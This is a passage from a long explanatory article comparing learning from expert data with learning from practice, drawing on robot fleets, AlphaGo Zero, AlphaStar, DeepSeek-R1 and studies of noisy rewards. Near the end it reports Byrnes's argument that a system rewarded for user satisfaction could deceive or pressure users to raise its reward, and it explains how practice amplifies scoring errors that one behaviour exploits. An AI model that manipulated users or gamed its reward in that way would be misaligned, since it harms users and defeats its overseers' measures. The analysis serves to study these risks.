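|---|---|
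| Demonstrations only | 0.68 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.77 |
| LWD before practice | 0.79 |
| LWD after practice | 0.91 |

Nearly half of LWD's improvement over training on demonstrations came before its robots started to practise. Better use of old recordings, including failures and play data, therefore contributed about as much as new experience.

LWD averaged 95% across all eight tasks. Wang and colleagues call this a success rate, but it combines two measures. In the grocery tasks, each episode counted as a success or a failure. In the long tasks, human raters gave each step 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that the robot finished 91% of the cocktails. If a cocktail required six steps and each independently worked 91% of the time, the robot would finish only 57%.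 The real figure may be higher, since the robot lost some points on steps it completed on a second try.

### Failures that choose what to copy

In October 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI took a simpler approach with a much larger fleet. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, called FERT (failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning), uses no value function and no advantages. After the demonstrations and corrections, the policy copies only successful episodes, and the failures determine which parts of them it practises most:

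1. An operator marks each finished episode as a success or a failure. Successes go into a store that the whole fleet shares.
2. From each failure, the software takes up to three seconds of recording, ending a third of a second before the episode stopped.
3. It searches every stored success for the stretch that looks most like this clip, comparing camera images and joint positions. The matching stretch can last up to twice as long as the clip.
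4. It keeps the ten best matches, each from a different episode, and adds one second before and after.
5. Training then uses the actions in these stretches more often.

If a robot drops the lid, for example, the search finds moments when other robots successfully placed a lid. The policy never learns to copy the failed actions.

After each failure, the sampling weight of a one-second chunk of actions changes according to

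$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + \text{overlap}$$

The overlap is the share of the chunk that lies within a matching stretch. A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. If all of it matches, its weight rises to 1.44, and if none of it matches, its weight falls to 0.44, so training uses a fully matching chunk more than three times as often as one with no match. Because of the factor of 0.88, old failures gradually count less than recent ones.

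The paper gives a theoretical argument for this. Suppose a task consists of independent stages that must all succeed, and stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$. The overall success rate is

$$J = \prod_k (1 - \phi_k)$$

Under a simplified model of training, the benefit of a small update on a successful action from stage $k$ is proportional to $\phi_k^2$, where $\phi_k$ is the stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 10% of the time therefore gives 25 times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 2% of the time, but uniform copying weights them equally.

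On phone packing with 16 robots, uniform copying of successes lowered the success rate from the starting policy's 79.2% to 64.2%, while FERT raised it to 86.7%. The same theory implies that even uniform copying should help a little if the steps are small and the data come from the current policy. The harm may have come from the training data, since FERT's store doesn't include the original demonstrations and corrections. A policy that practises only its own successes trains mostly on what it can already do, and may lose its ability to recover.

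FERT is also sensitive to its settings, and three changes each made success rates lower than with no practice at all. Leaving out the extra second before and after each match reduced success to 57.5%. Sending updated policies to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%, and replacing the factor 0.88 with 0.8 gave 70.8%.

Another likely weakness is that the search relies on the last few seconds to show what the policy needs to practise. If the robot puts the charger in badly and the lid won't close two minutes later, FERT will look for examples of closing lids. A good value function could have detected the problem when the robot put the charger in.

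### What each stage added

The study tested every policy in 120 trials per task, on two robots that had collected none of the training data. The FERT column shows the results from the largest fleet for each task. In RLT, a small network on one robot learns to adjust the movements of a fixed policy, with an operator's help. The last column gives the average for six people steering the robot remotely.

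| Task | Demonstrations | After corrections | RLT | RECAP | FERT | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
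| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

Corrections raised the success rate by 44.7 percentage points and practice by only 16.3, but practice cut the remaining failures from 19.0% to 2.7%. The final policies also did better than the average operator on every task, though some operators were much better than average at phone packing, where individual results ranged from 5 to 19 successes in 20 attempts.

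As the fleet grew, corrections no longer improved performance consistently. On phone charging, the success rate was 59.2% with either four or eight robots. On phone packing it rose only from 65.0% to 67.5% between eight and 16 robots, and on stool assembly it fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots well. They then trained a new policy for the three hardest tasks on the corrections from all the earlier fleets. This raised the success rate on phone packing to 79.2%, so more corrections were still useful on at least that task.

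On stool assembly, corrections from a single robot reduced the policy's success rate from 63.3% to 1.7%, possibly because the policy adapted too closely to one machine and one operator.

FERT also needed a large enough fleet. The next table shows its success rates by number of robots.

| Task | Before practice | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | – | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
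| Folding clothes | 85.8% | – | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

In every task, the smallest fleet ended up with a worse policy than it started with. For the stool and the phone box, even eight robots weren't enough. The researchers suspect that small fleets collect too few different successes to match the failures that occur. Some of the smaller differences, such as two failures instead of four in 120 flower trials, could easily be due to chance.

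Each robot had the same collection time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots collected about six times as much data as 16. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement came from the variety of robots or from the additional data. If it came mostly from the additional data, a smaller fleet could get the same result by collecting for longer.

### A day with 96 robots

The largest run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 episodes. With that many machines, faults were frequent. The researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 robots, including network failures, empty batteries and joint problems, and a new group of faults began every 22 minutes on average.

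Each robot therefore worked independently of the others, and the software restarted only the machines that had failed. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. From the day's records, the researchers estimated that the fleet would have completed only 33% as many episodes if every policy update had waited for one episode from each robot, mainly because resets and attempts took very different amounts of time. Individual robots completed between 45 and 222 episodes that day.

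### How fair the comparison was

FERT beat RECAP on phone packing, 98.3% to 75.0%, but the comparison was not a fair one. The researchers developed FERT themselves and tested several settings for it, but reported no such tests for RECAP. They also ran RECAP for only one round. In Physical Intelligence's own box assembly experiment with RECAP, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

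The researchers also changed RECAP by using a small value network for each task instead of one pretrained on many tasks, and by starting from a policy that had never trained with tags. Physical Intelligence had used tags from pretraining onwards. The comparison in *Learning while Deploying* has a similar limitation, because its developers adapted RECAP to train one policy for many tasks.

The amount of data differed even more. For phone packing, RECAP had 458 new episodes in addition to the 978 from the correction stage, while FERT's largest fleet collected 9,834. At the average of about 102 episodes per robot, a fleet of four would have collected about 410 episodes and a fleet of eight about 820. FERT reached 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight, both below RECAP's 75.0%. But on phone charging, FERT was already ahead with four robots.

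RLT needed even less data, reaching 85.0% on phone packing with about 40 episodes on one robot and frequent help from an operator. That is close to the 86.7% FERT reached with 16 robots. FERT probably learns less from each episode than a method with a critic and corrections, at least on this task. But nobody has to steer its robots during practice, so a company with a large fleet can collect many more episodes.

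### What people still did

None of these systems learned without people. They differ mainly in whether operators still had to correct the robots once practice had begun.

| Work | RECAP | LWD | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | For pretraining and for each task | Before practice, plus guided play around failures | Before practice |
| Corrections | During practice, except for T-shirts and shorts | During practice, when an operator judged them necessary | Before practice only |
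| Outcome labels | One per episode, based on several quality ratings | Success or failure for each episode | Success or failure for each episode |
| Resets | By people | Probably by people | By people |

FERT's correction stage took a lot of human work. Operators controlled the robot for 58.4% of the time in the stage's 978 phone-packing episodes. At two and a half minutes per episode, that is about 24 hours of steering for one task, not counting the time operators spent watching.

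Practice required less skill from people, but the amount of work grew with the number of robots. The 96 robots finished about 24 episodes a minute, and after each one somebody had to mark the result and put the phone, manual, cable and adapter back in place. If this took 30 seconds per episode, it would have kept 12 people busy all day.

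## How much to teach and how much to leave to practice

Operators spent about 24 hours steering robots through phone packing before the fleet practised on its own. Less teaching might have been enough, or more might have made the practice unnecessary. We can't tell from one robot project, but several teams have trained pairs of systems that differ mainly in how much expert data they received.

### Go with and without human games

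AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, learned from both sources. As Silver (2016) describes, its networks trained on human experts' moves and on *self-play*, games that the program played against itself. In 2017 its developer, DeepMind, left out the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the result, AlphaGo Zero. It started from random moves and learned as follows:

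1. For each position, a network outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction $v$ of who will win.
2. A search simulates 1,600 continuations, guided by these outputs. It examines promising moves more often, which gives improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
3. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
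4. Training brings the network's outputs closer to the search's probabilities and the actual result, and the next games use the improved network.

The loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the network's weights small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the 10%, and the next search starts from a better guess. So the network still learns by copying, but it copies its own search instead of a person.

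After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
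| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win is weak evidence about the effect of training on human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same data, the new design was about 1,200 Elo points stronger. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used the new design and the same learning algorithm but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Even this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used handcrafted inputs and a handcrafted method of playing out positions quickly.

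Silver and colleagues also trained the same network design on human Go games alone. The resulting program was stronger at first and always better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program surpassed its playing strength within 24 hours.

Go suits practice unusually well. The rules are exact, so the search can simulate any continuation without error, and the winner is always clear. Self-play also removes the problem of rare success. Two equal players each win about half their games, even if both move at random, so each result provides close to one bit of information, the maximum for a win or a loss. A lost game uses only computing time, whereas a single packing robot, at four minutes per attempt, would need 37 years for 4.9 million attempts.

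### StarCraft without human games

The strategy game StarCraft II also has exact rules and a clear winner, but practice without human games failed. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the opponent is doing. A game takes thousands of actions, with about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. AlphaStar, the program described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), had no search to improve its moves.

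Its developers expected exploration to be the main difficulty. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units does worse as soon as it builds aircraft, because it can't use them yet. Random variation will almost never produce the long, exact sequence of actions that makes aircraft useful. In self-play, two beginners each win half their games, but neither uses a strategy worth learning.

AlphaStar used human data in three ways. It first learned a policy by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During practice, a penalty kept its actions close to those of that first policy. In some games it also got a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. The first policy rated above 84% of ranked players, and after 44 days of practice the final versions rated above 99.8%.

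Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed in a smaller experiment, with one map and shorter training.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying, without practice | 936 |
| Copying, then practice | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418. Practice from scratch didn't reach the "very easy" opponent's score, though a longer run might have. Practice after copying added only 84 points to the copied policy's score, and adding the penalty raised it by another 380. The human games were therefore more useful as a lasting influence on practice than as a starting point.

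People can also build their knowledge into the reward. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the game Dota 2, had developers who designed the rewards it practised with by hand and simplified some of the game's rules.

### A reasoning model without worked solutions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar pair of language models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the model practised with GRPO and was rewarded according to simple rules, which checked the format and either checked the final answer or ran the code. During practice the model began to check its own work and reconsider its approach, although no example had shown it how.

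Its text was hard to read, however, and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers addressed this in the second model:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. The model practised, with an additional reward for keeping to one language.
3. It wrote many solutions. The developers kept the best, added data from other kinds of task to make about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned on them.
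4. It practised again, this time also for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek later published scores for each stage. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem mathematics contest, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
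| R1 after the first practice | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| R1 after 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

The base model had scored 15.6% on AIME, so a few thousand examples produced much of the improvement. But the final R1 scored only about half a problem higher than R1-Zero on that contest, and lower on the science questions. The examples mainly made the model's text readable and taught it to follow instructions.

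Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't fully separate teaching from practice, because R1's first examples came partly from R1-Zero's own solutions, which people had edited. R1-Zero also depended on human data, since unlike AlphaGo Zero it started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including worked mathematics.

### Changed rules and forgotten skills

A score on the training task doesn't show how training affected a model's other abilities. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then changed a rule in each. In one task, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model had to find its way through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and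 "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

| Task with the changed rule | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at the changed task every time, while practice made it somewhat better. But Chu and colleagues still needed fine-tuning. Their base model didn't follow the required answer format, so practice from scratch failed. Practice also couldn't fix a model that had already trained too long on the examples.

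The title of Chu and colleagues' paper claims too much. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) points out that when every training example contains the same instructions, a model can learn to ignore them. This is a false cue, like the brake light on the dashboard. Fine-tuning on varied instructions removed much of the problem in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the examples also included worked reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues' result is therefore probably due as much to narrow examples as to copying.

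*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had reached the same score on a new task through different training methods, and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier skills. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its new policy had moved from the old one, measured on the new task.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the old policy gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 1% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If practice raises the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor until the policy is always right, the new policy gives A 97% of the time and B 3%. Its distance from the old policy, measured with the same log ratio as the penalty for leaving the reference policy, is $\ln(1/0.31) \approx 1.2$. If the expert's examples all use B, a perfect copy of the expert always answers B, and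 its distance from the old policy is $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$. The copy has moved about four times as far, although both policies are always right.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in a small image task by constructing training examples that moved the policy as little as possible. Fine-tuning on these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The choice of answers to learn from therefore matters more than the algorithm. Their 2026 self-distillation method applies this by training the model on answers it wrote itself.

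### Whether practice adds new ability

If practice mostly strengthens answers that a model already gives, it may never teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let each model try every problem up to hundreds of times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

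$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With one attempt, the models that had practised did better than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Say the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time, and practice changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the harder one and averages 96%, while the trained model averages only 50% because it never solves the harder one. Practice made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let the model solve problems that the base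 model couldn't.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found valid reasoning in most of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted only attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. By that measure, the model that had practised stayed ahead on AIME however many attempts each model had. However, a language model judged the reasoning, and its mistakes add error to the results.

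Another reply is that the practice was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. They penalized the model for moving away from a reference policy, but regularly replaced that policy with a newer version of the model so that it could move further over time. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, the range of solvable problems shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

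The two sets of results are reasonably compatible. A problem that the model never solves brings no reward, so short practice on a fixed set of hard problems can only make the model more reliable at what it can already do. Longer practice on varied tasks can build skills that make other problems solvable. AlphaGo Zero started with no learned skill and came to prefer corner sequences that no professional had known, so reinforcement learning can clearly produce new behaviour. But AlphaGo Zero used a search that found better moves than its network did alone, and language models usually practise without such a search.

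Practice also sharpened the robot policies of 2026. Their attempts grew more alike in *ExToken*, and in the 96-robot fleet they copied only their own successes. People mostly want a packing robot to be reliable at something it can already do, but a mathematician with an open problem would care more about the one attempt in a thousand that solves it.

### Setting the balance during training

The simplest schedule is to copy the expert first and then practise. The developers must choose when to switch, and after that nothing stops the policy from losing what it learned from the expert. AlphaStar's results suggest that keeping the expert's influence during practice helps, but developers must then decide how strong it should be and when it should end.

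LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds expert solutions to GRPO's groups. For each problem, the model writes seven solutions and a stronger model supplies the eighth. If all seven of the model's attempts fail and the expert's succeeds, the group's average reward is 0.125, and the expert's solution gets an advantage of +0.875. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage is only +0.125, and if all seven do, it is zero. The expert therefore has the most influence on problems where the model fails, even though its share of the data stays the same. Yan and colleagues report an average gain of more than six points over earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics tests.

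In October 2026, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, made the share itself something to learn. Their method divides each episode into blocks of 100 steps. At the start of each block, a random draw gives control to the expert with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise to the learner. The learner practises on its own blocks and imitates the expert on the expert's blocks. After each batch of $N$ blocks, the share moves in the direction of

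$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{z_j - \lambda}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\,\hat A_j - c_E\,\sigma$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the expert played block $j$ and 0 if the learner did, $\hat A_j$ is the block's advantage, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these advantages, and $c_E = 0.3$ is a price for using the expert. (The formula leaves out the discounting of later blocks.)

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the fraction is +2 for an expert block and −2 for a learner block. Suppose that early in training two expert blocks have advantages of +5 and +3, and two learner blocks have −3 and −5. The products of fraction and advantage average 8, which is the gap between the expert's mean advantage and the learner's. The standard deviation of the advantages is 4.8, so the penalty is 1.4. That makes $g$ about +6.6, so the expert gets more control.

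Later, the expert's blocks have advantages of +4 and −3, and the learner's have +3 and −4. The gap has shrunk to 1 and the penalty is 1.2, so $g$ is −0.2 and the expert loses control even though it is still slightly ahead. Without the penalty, their shares of control would stop changing once the learner had caught up, and the learner would keep sharing control with an expert no better than itself. This happened on 13 of 25 tasks when Affinita and colleagues set the penalty to zero.

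Block length also matters, and lengths between about 75 and 300 steps worked best in their tests. If the two switched at every step, the result of one action would depend mostly on which of them acted next, and the comparison would be nearly all noise. If the blocks were very long, there would be too few to compare.

The comparison of methods covered 34 simulated tasks, with experts that typically reached 60–70% of the best score. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach 75% of the best final score any method achieved, and the average final score as a share of the best. In jump-start reinforcement learning, the expert plays the opening of each episode, and this opening gets shorter as the learner improves.

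| Method | Median steps (millions) | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 5.1 | 0.958 |
| Jump-start reinforcement learning | 5.8 | 0.889 |
| Copying, then practice | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Share falling to zero over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 | 0.849 |
| Practice only | 11.9 | 0.665 |

The four methods in the table that use the expert cut training time roughly in half, but others saved less. Reducing the expert's share to zero over 5 million steps required 8.7 million training steps in total. Kickstarting, in which the learner takes every action but trains partly to match the expert's choices, required 10.1 million. In grid mazes with sparse rewards, copying first was fastest, but it failed on the largest mazes, which the copied examples covered poorly. The learned share worked on those mazes because the expert helped from positions the learner itself had reached, as in DAgger.

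An expert can be useful even if it always fails. In one test, a simulated puck had to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The expert planned the shortest route but ignored the slipping, so it never got across. The learner adopted the route but kept further from the holes, and succeeded in 98.5% of episodes. Jump-start learning succeeded in 28%, and a learner that relied on practice alone never left the start.

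The method needs an expert that can take over at any moment in thousands of parallel simulations, so in practice the expert has to be a program. The method also gives the expert the same share of control in every situation, even if it is excellent at the hand-over and poor at the lid. An older technique by Nair and colleagues (2018) copies a demonstrated action only where the critic rates it above the policy's own, so it depends on the critic comparing the two correctly.

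*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) adapts the idea to recordings that show what happened but not which actions the expert took. The method infers the missing actions from the learner's own exploration and uses a confidence measure to decide when to follow the expert. It earned up to 130% more reward than ordinary Q-learning.

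### The case for an era of experience

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaStar, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the balance will shift heavily towards practice. They say that developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that copying people can't produce discoveries no person has made, while a system's own experience gets better as the system does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million of its own, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

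Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. If an expert scores cake recipes without tasting the cakes, a system trained on those scores can't find a good recipe that the expert underrates. They call a reward *grounded* if it comes from the consequences of an action, such as a report from someone who has eaten the cake. They also suggest using exam results, heart rate or the strength of a new material. A user would state a goal, and a network would combine suitable measurements into a reward, correcting the combination over time according to the user's satisfaction. The system would learn over months or years instead of in separate short episodes.

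Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their essay that a system acting alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and that one that no longer reasons in human terms may be harder to understand. They expect that people can often correct a bad reward before it does much harm, but they say this is not guaranteed.

Part of their argument holds up well. AlphaGo Zero, the learner on the frozen lake and the robots that became more reliable than their operators all either surpassed their experts or had none. But the ceiling they describe applies only to systems that learn purely by copying. Expert data did not hold back AlphaStar's later practice, and removing it made the program far worse. Expert data can hold a learner back if the expert stays involved throughout, as on the 13 tasks without a penalty.

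The examples also don't support starting without human data. AlphaProof had its 100,000 proofs and R1-Zero had its pretraining. AlphaGo Zero did start without human data, but it had a perfect simulator of the game. The essay describes no equivalent for a health assistant beyond a learned model of the world, which would make errors.

Learning from experience can also be slow. If an assistant has to wait three months to see whether its advice improved someone's fitness, it gets only four results per user a year, each affected by everything else in that person's life. Silver and Sutton mention that the slowness of real-world trials might slow AI that improves itself, but it would slow useful learning just as much.

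The most serious objection comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argued in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a sufficiently capable system rewarded for a user's satisfaction could raise it by deceiving or pressuring the user. Correcting the reward through more user feedback doesn't help if the system can influence that feedback too. The successes of practice in Go and formal proof don't answer this objection, because fixed rules determine success there and the system can't influence them. Grounded measurements such as heart rate and exam results avoid an expert's prejudices, but they are still only proxies for health and learning. On present evidence, Silver and Sutton are right about tasks with exact scores, but for other tasks their proposal is still a research programme.

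### Choosing a balance

A policy needs enough teaching to succeed occasionally before it can learn from practice, and a short trial can estimate how often it succeeds. If it fails in all of 100 attempts, its success rate is probably below 3%. At 3%, only about one in five groups of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure for GRPO to compare. At 12%, about two thirds of groups do, and more teaching then helps less than letting the policy practise. At 95%, the share falls back to a third, so learning from practice slows down again unless the tasks get harder.

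The less reliable the score, the less a system can safely practise, no matter how likely it is to succeed. Practice in simulation, which the driving developers used, can reduce the harm from failures, but the simulator's errors then become part of the score.

| Condition | Favours more teaching | Favours more practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failed attempt | Injury, damage or a long reset; keep an operator ready to take over | Only computing time, as in Go |
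| Reliability of the score | An opinion or a rough measurement; practise briefly and stay close to the reference policy | An exact check, such as a formal proof or the rules of a game |
| Quality of the experts | Skilled, consistent and still better than the policy | Weak, slow or already overtaken; use them early and then withdraw them |
| Chance of early success | Near zero; add demonstrations, or let an expert play part of each episode | At least several attempts in a hundred succeed |

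## Feedback that is wrong by chance and feedback that can be exploited

How far a system can safely practise depends on who or what scores its attempts. A tired operator may pass a crooked lid, a camera classifier may mistake a half-folded sock for a folded one, and a program's tests may miss an input that crashes it. Such errors slow learning if they affect good and bad methods alike, but if one way of acting reliably produces them, practice makes it more common.

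### Errors that ignore the method

Suppose a scorer passes a share $a$ of failed attempts and rejects a share $b$ of successful ones, whatever method the system used. A real success then scores $1-b$ on average, and a real failure scores $a$. The gap between them, which would be 1 without errors, shrinks to

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, $J$ is 0.7. A method that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected score of $a + Jp$, so one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.52 and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.45. The better method still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.07, and detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many attempts. When $J$ is 0, the scores contain no information about success. When $J$ is negative, failures score higher than successes on average, and training makes the policy worse.

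Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same problem. In their simplified model, the success rate $p$ changes at the speed

$$\dot p = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the updates and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. Any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same result as perfect scoring.

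They tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters that practised writing Python programs while the software falsified some of the scores. Learning stopped at $J = 0$ and reversed below it, as predicted. But real training runs end before learning reaches the predicted long-run result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, lists the results at $J = 0.3$. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% without errors.

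False passes probably do more harm than missed successes because failures are common early in practice. If a policy succeeds in 1% of attempts, a scorer with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ passes 0.8% of all attempts correctly and 9.9% wrongly, so only about one pass in 13 is real. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.3$, $J$ is again 0.7, but every pass is real. A method that copies only successful episodes, as the packing robots' did, would copy mostly failures with the first scorer, while with the second it would only discard 30% of the successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found the same asymmetry in sparse-reward tasks where the rewards came from models that compare images with text.

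### How much noise training can take

Measurements of tolerable noise vary widely. The table, which draws on Gupta and Joshi's survey, covers experiments in which researchers deliberately falsified the scores or the answer key in mathematics and programming tasks.

| Errors | Effect |
|---|---|
| Scores flipped for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors |
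| Scores flipped for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Scores flipped for up to 15% of whole groups | Best reward within 2 points of the error-free run |
| Scores flipped for 10% of single answers | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
| The model's own wrong answers in 10% of the answer key | 1.5 points lower |
| The model's own wrong answers in all of the answer key | 9.8 points lower |

The formula can't explain the two models' different results, since $J$ was 0.4 for the model that collapsed and only 0.2 for the one that didn't. It also can't explain why flipping single answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. Flipping single answers was probably worse because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. If all eight attempts fail and the scorer flips the whole group, the scores are still equal. If it flips each score independently with a probability of 10%,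 57% of such groups contain at least one false pass, which the policy learns to imitate.

Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. Subtracting $a$ from each score and dividing by $J$ gives

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1-a-b}$$

which averages exactly 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. These values grow as $J$ shrinks, which makes training less stable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, therefore developed a second correction that needs only the rate of false rejections. The software estimates this rate during practice by having a small language model re-examine some of the rejected answers.

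Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real checker. It didn't work when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. In that case, only rechecking the answer key worked.

### Learning from a coin toss

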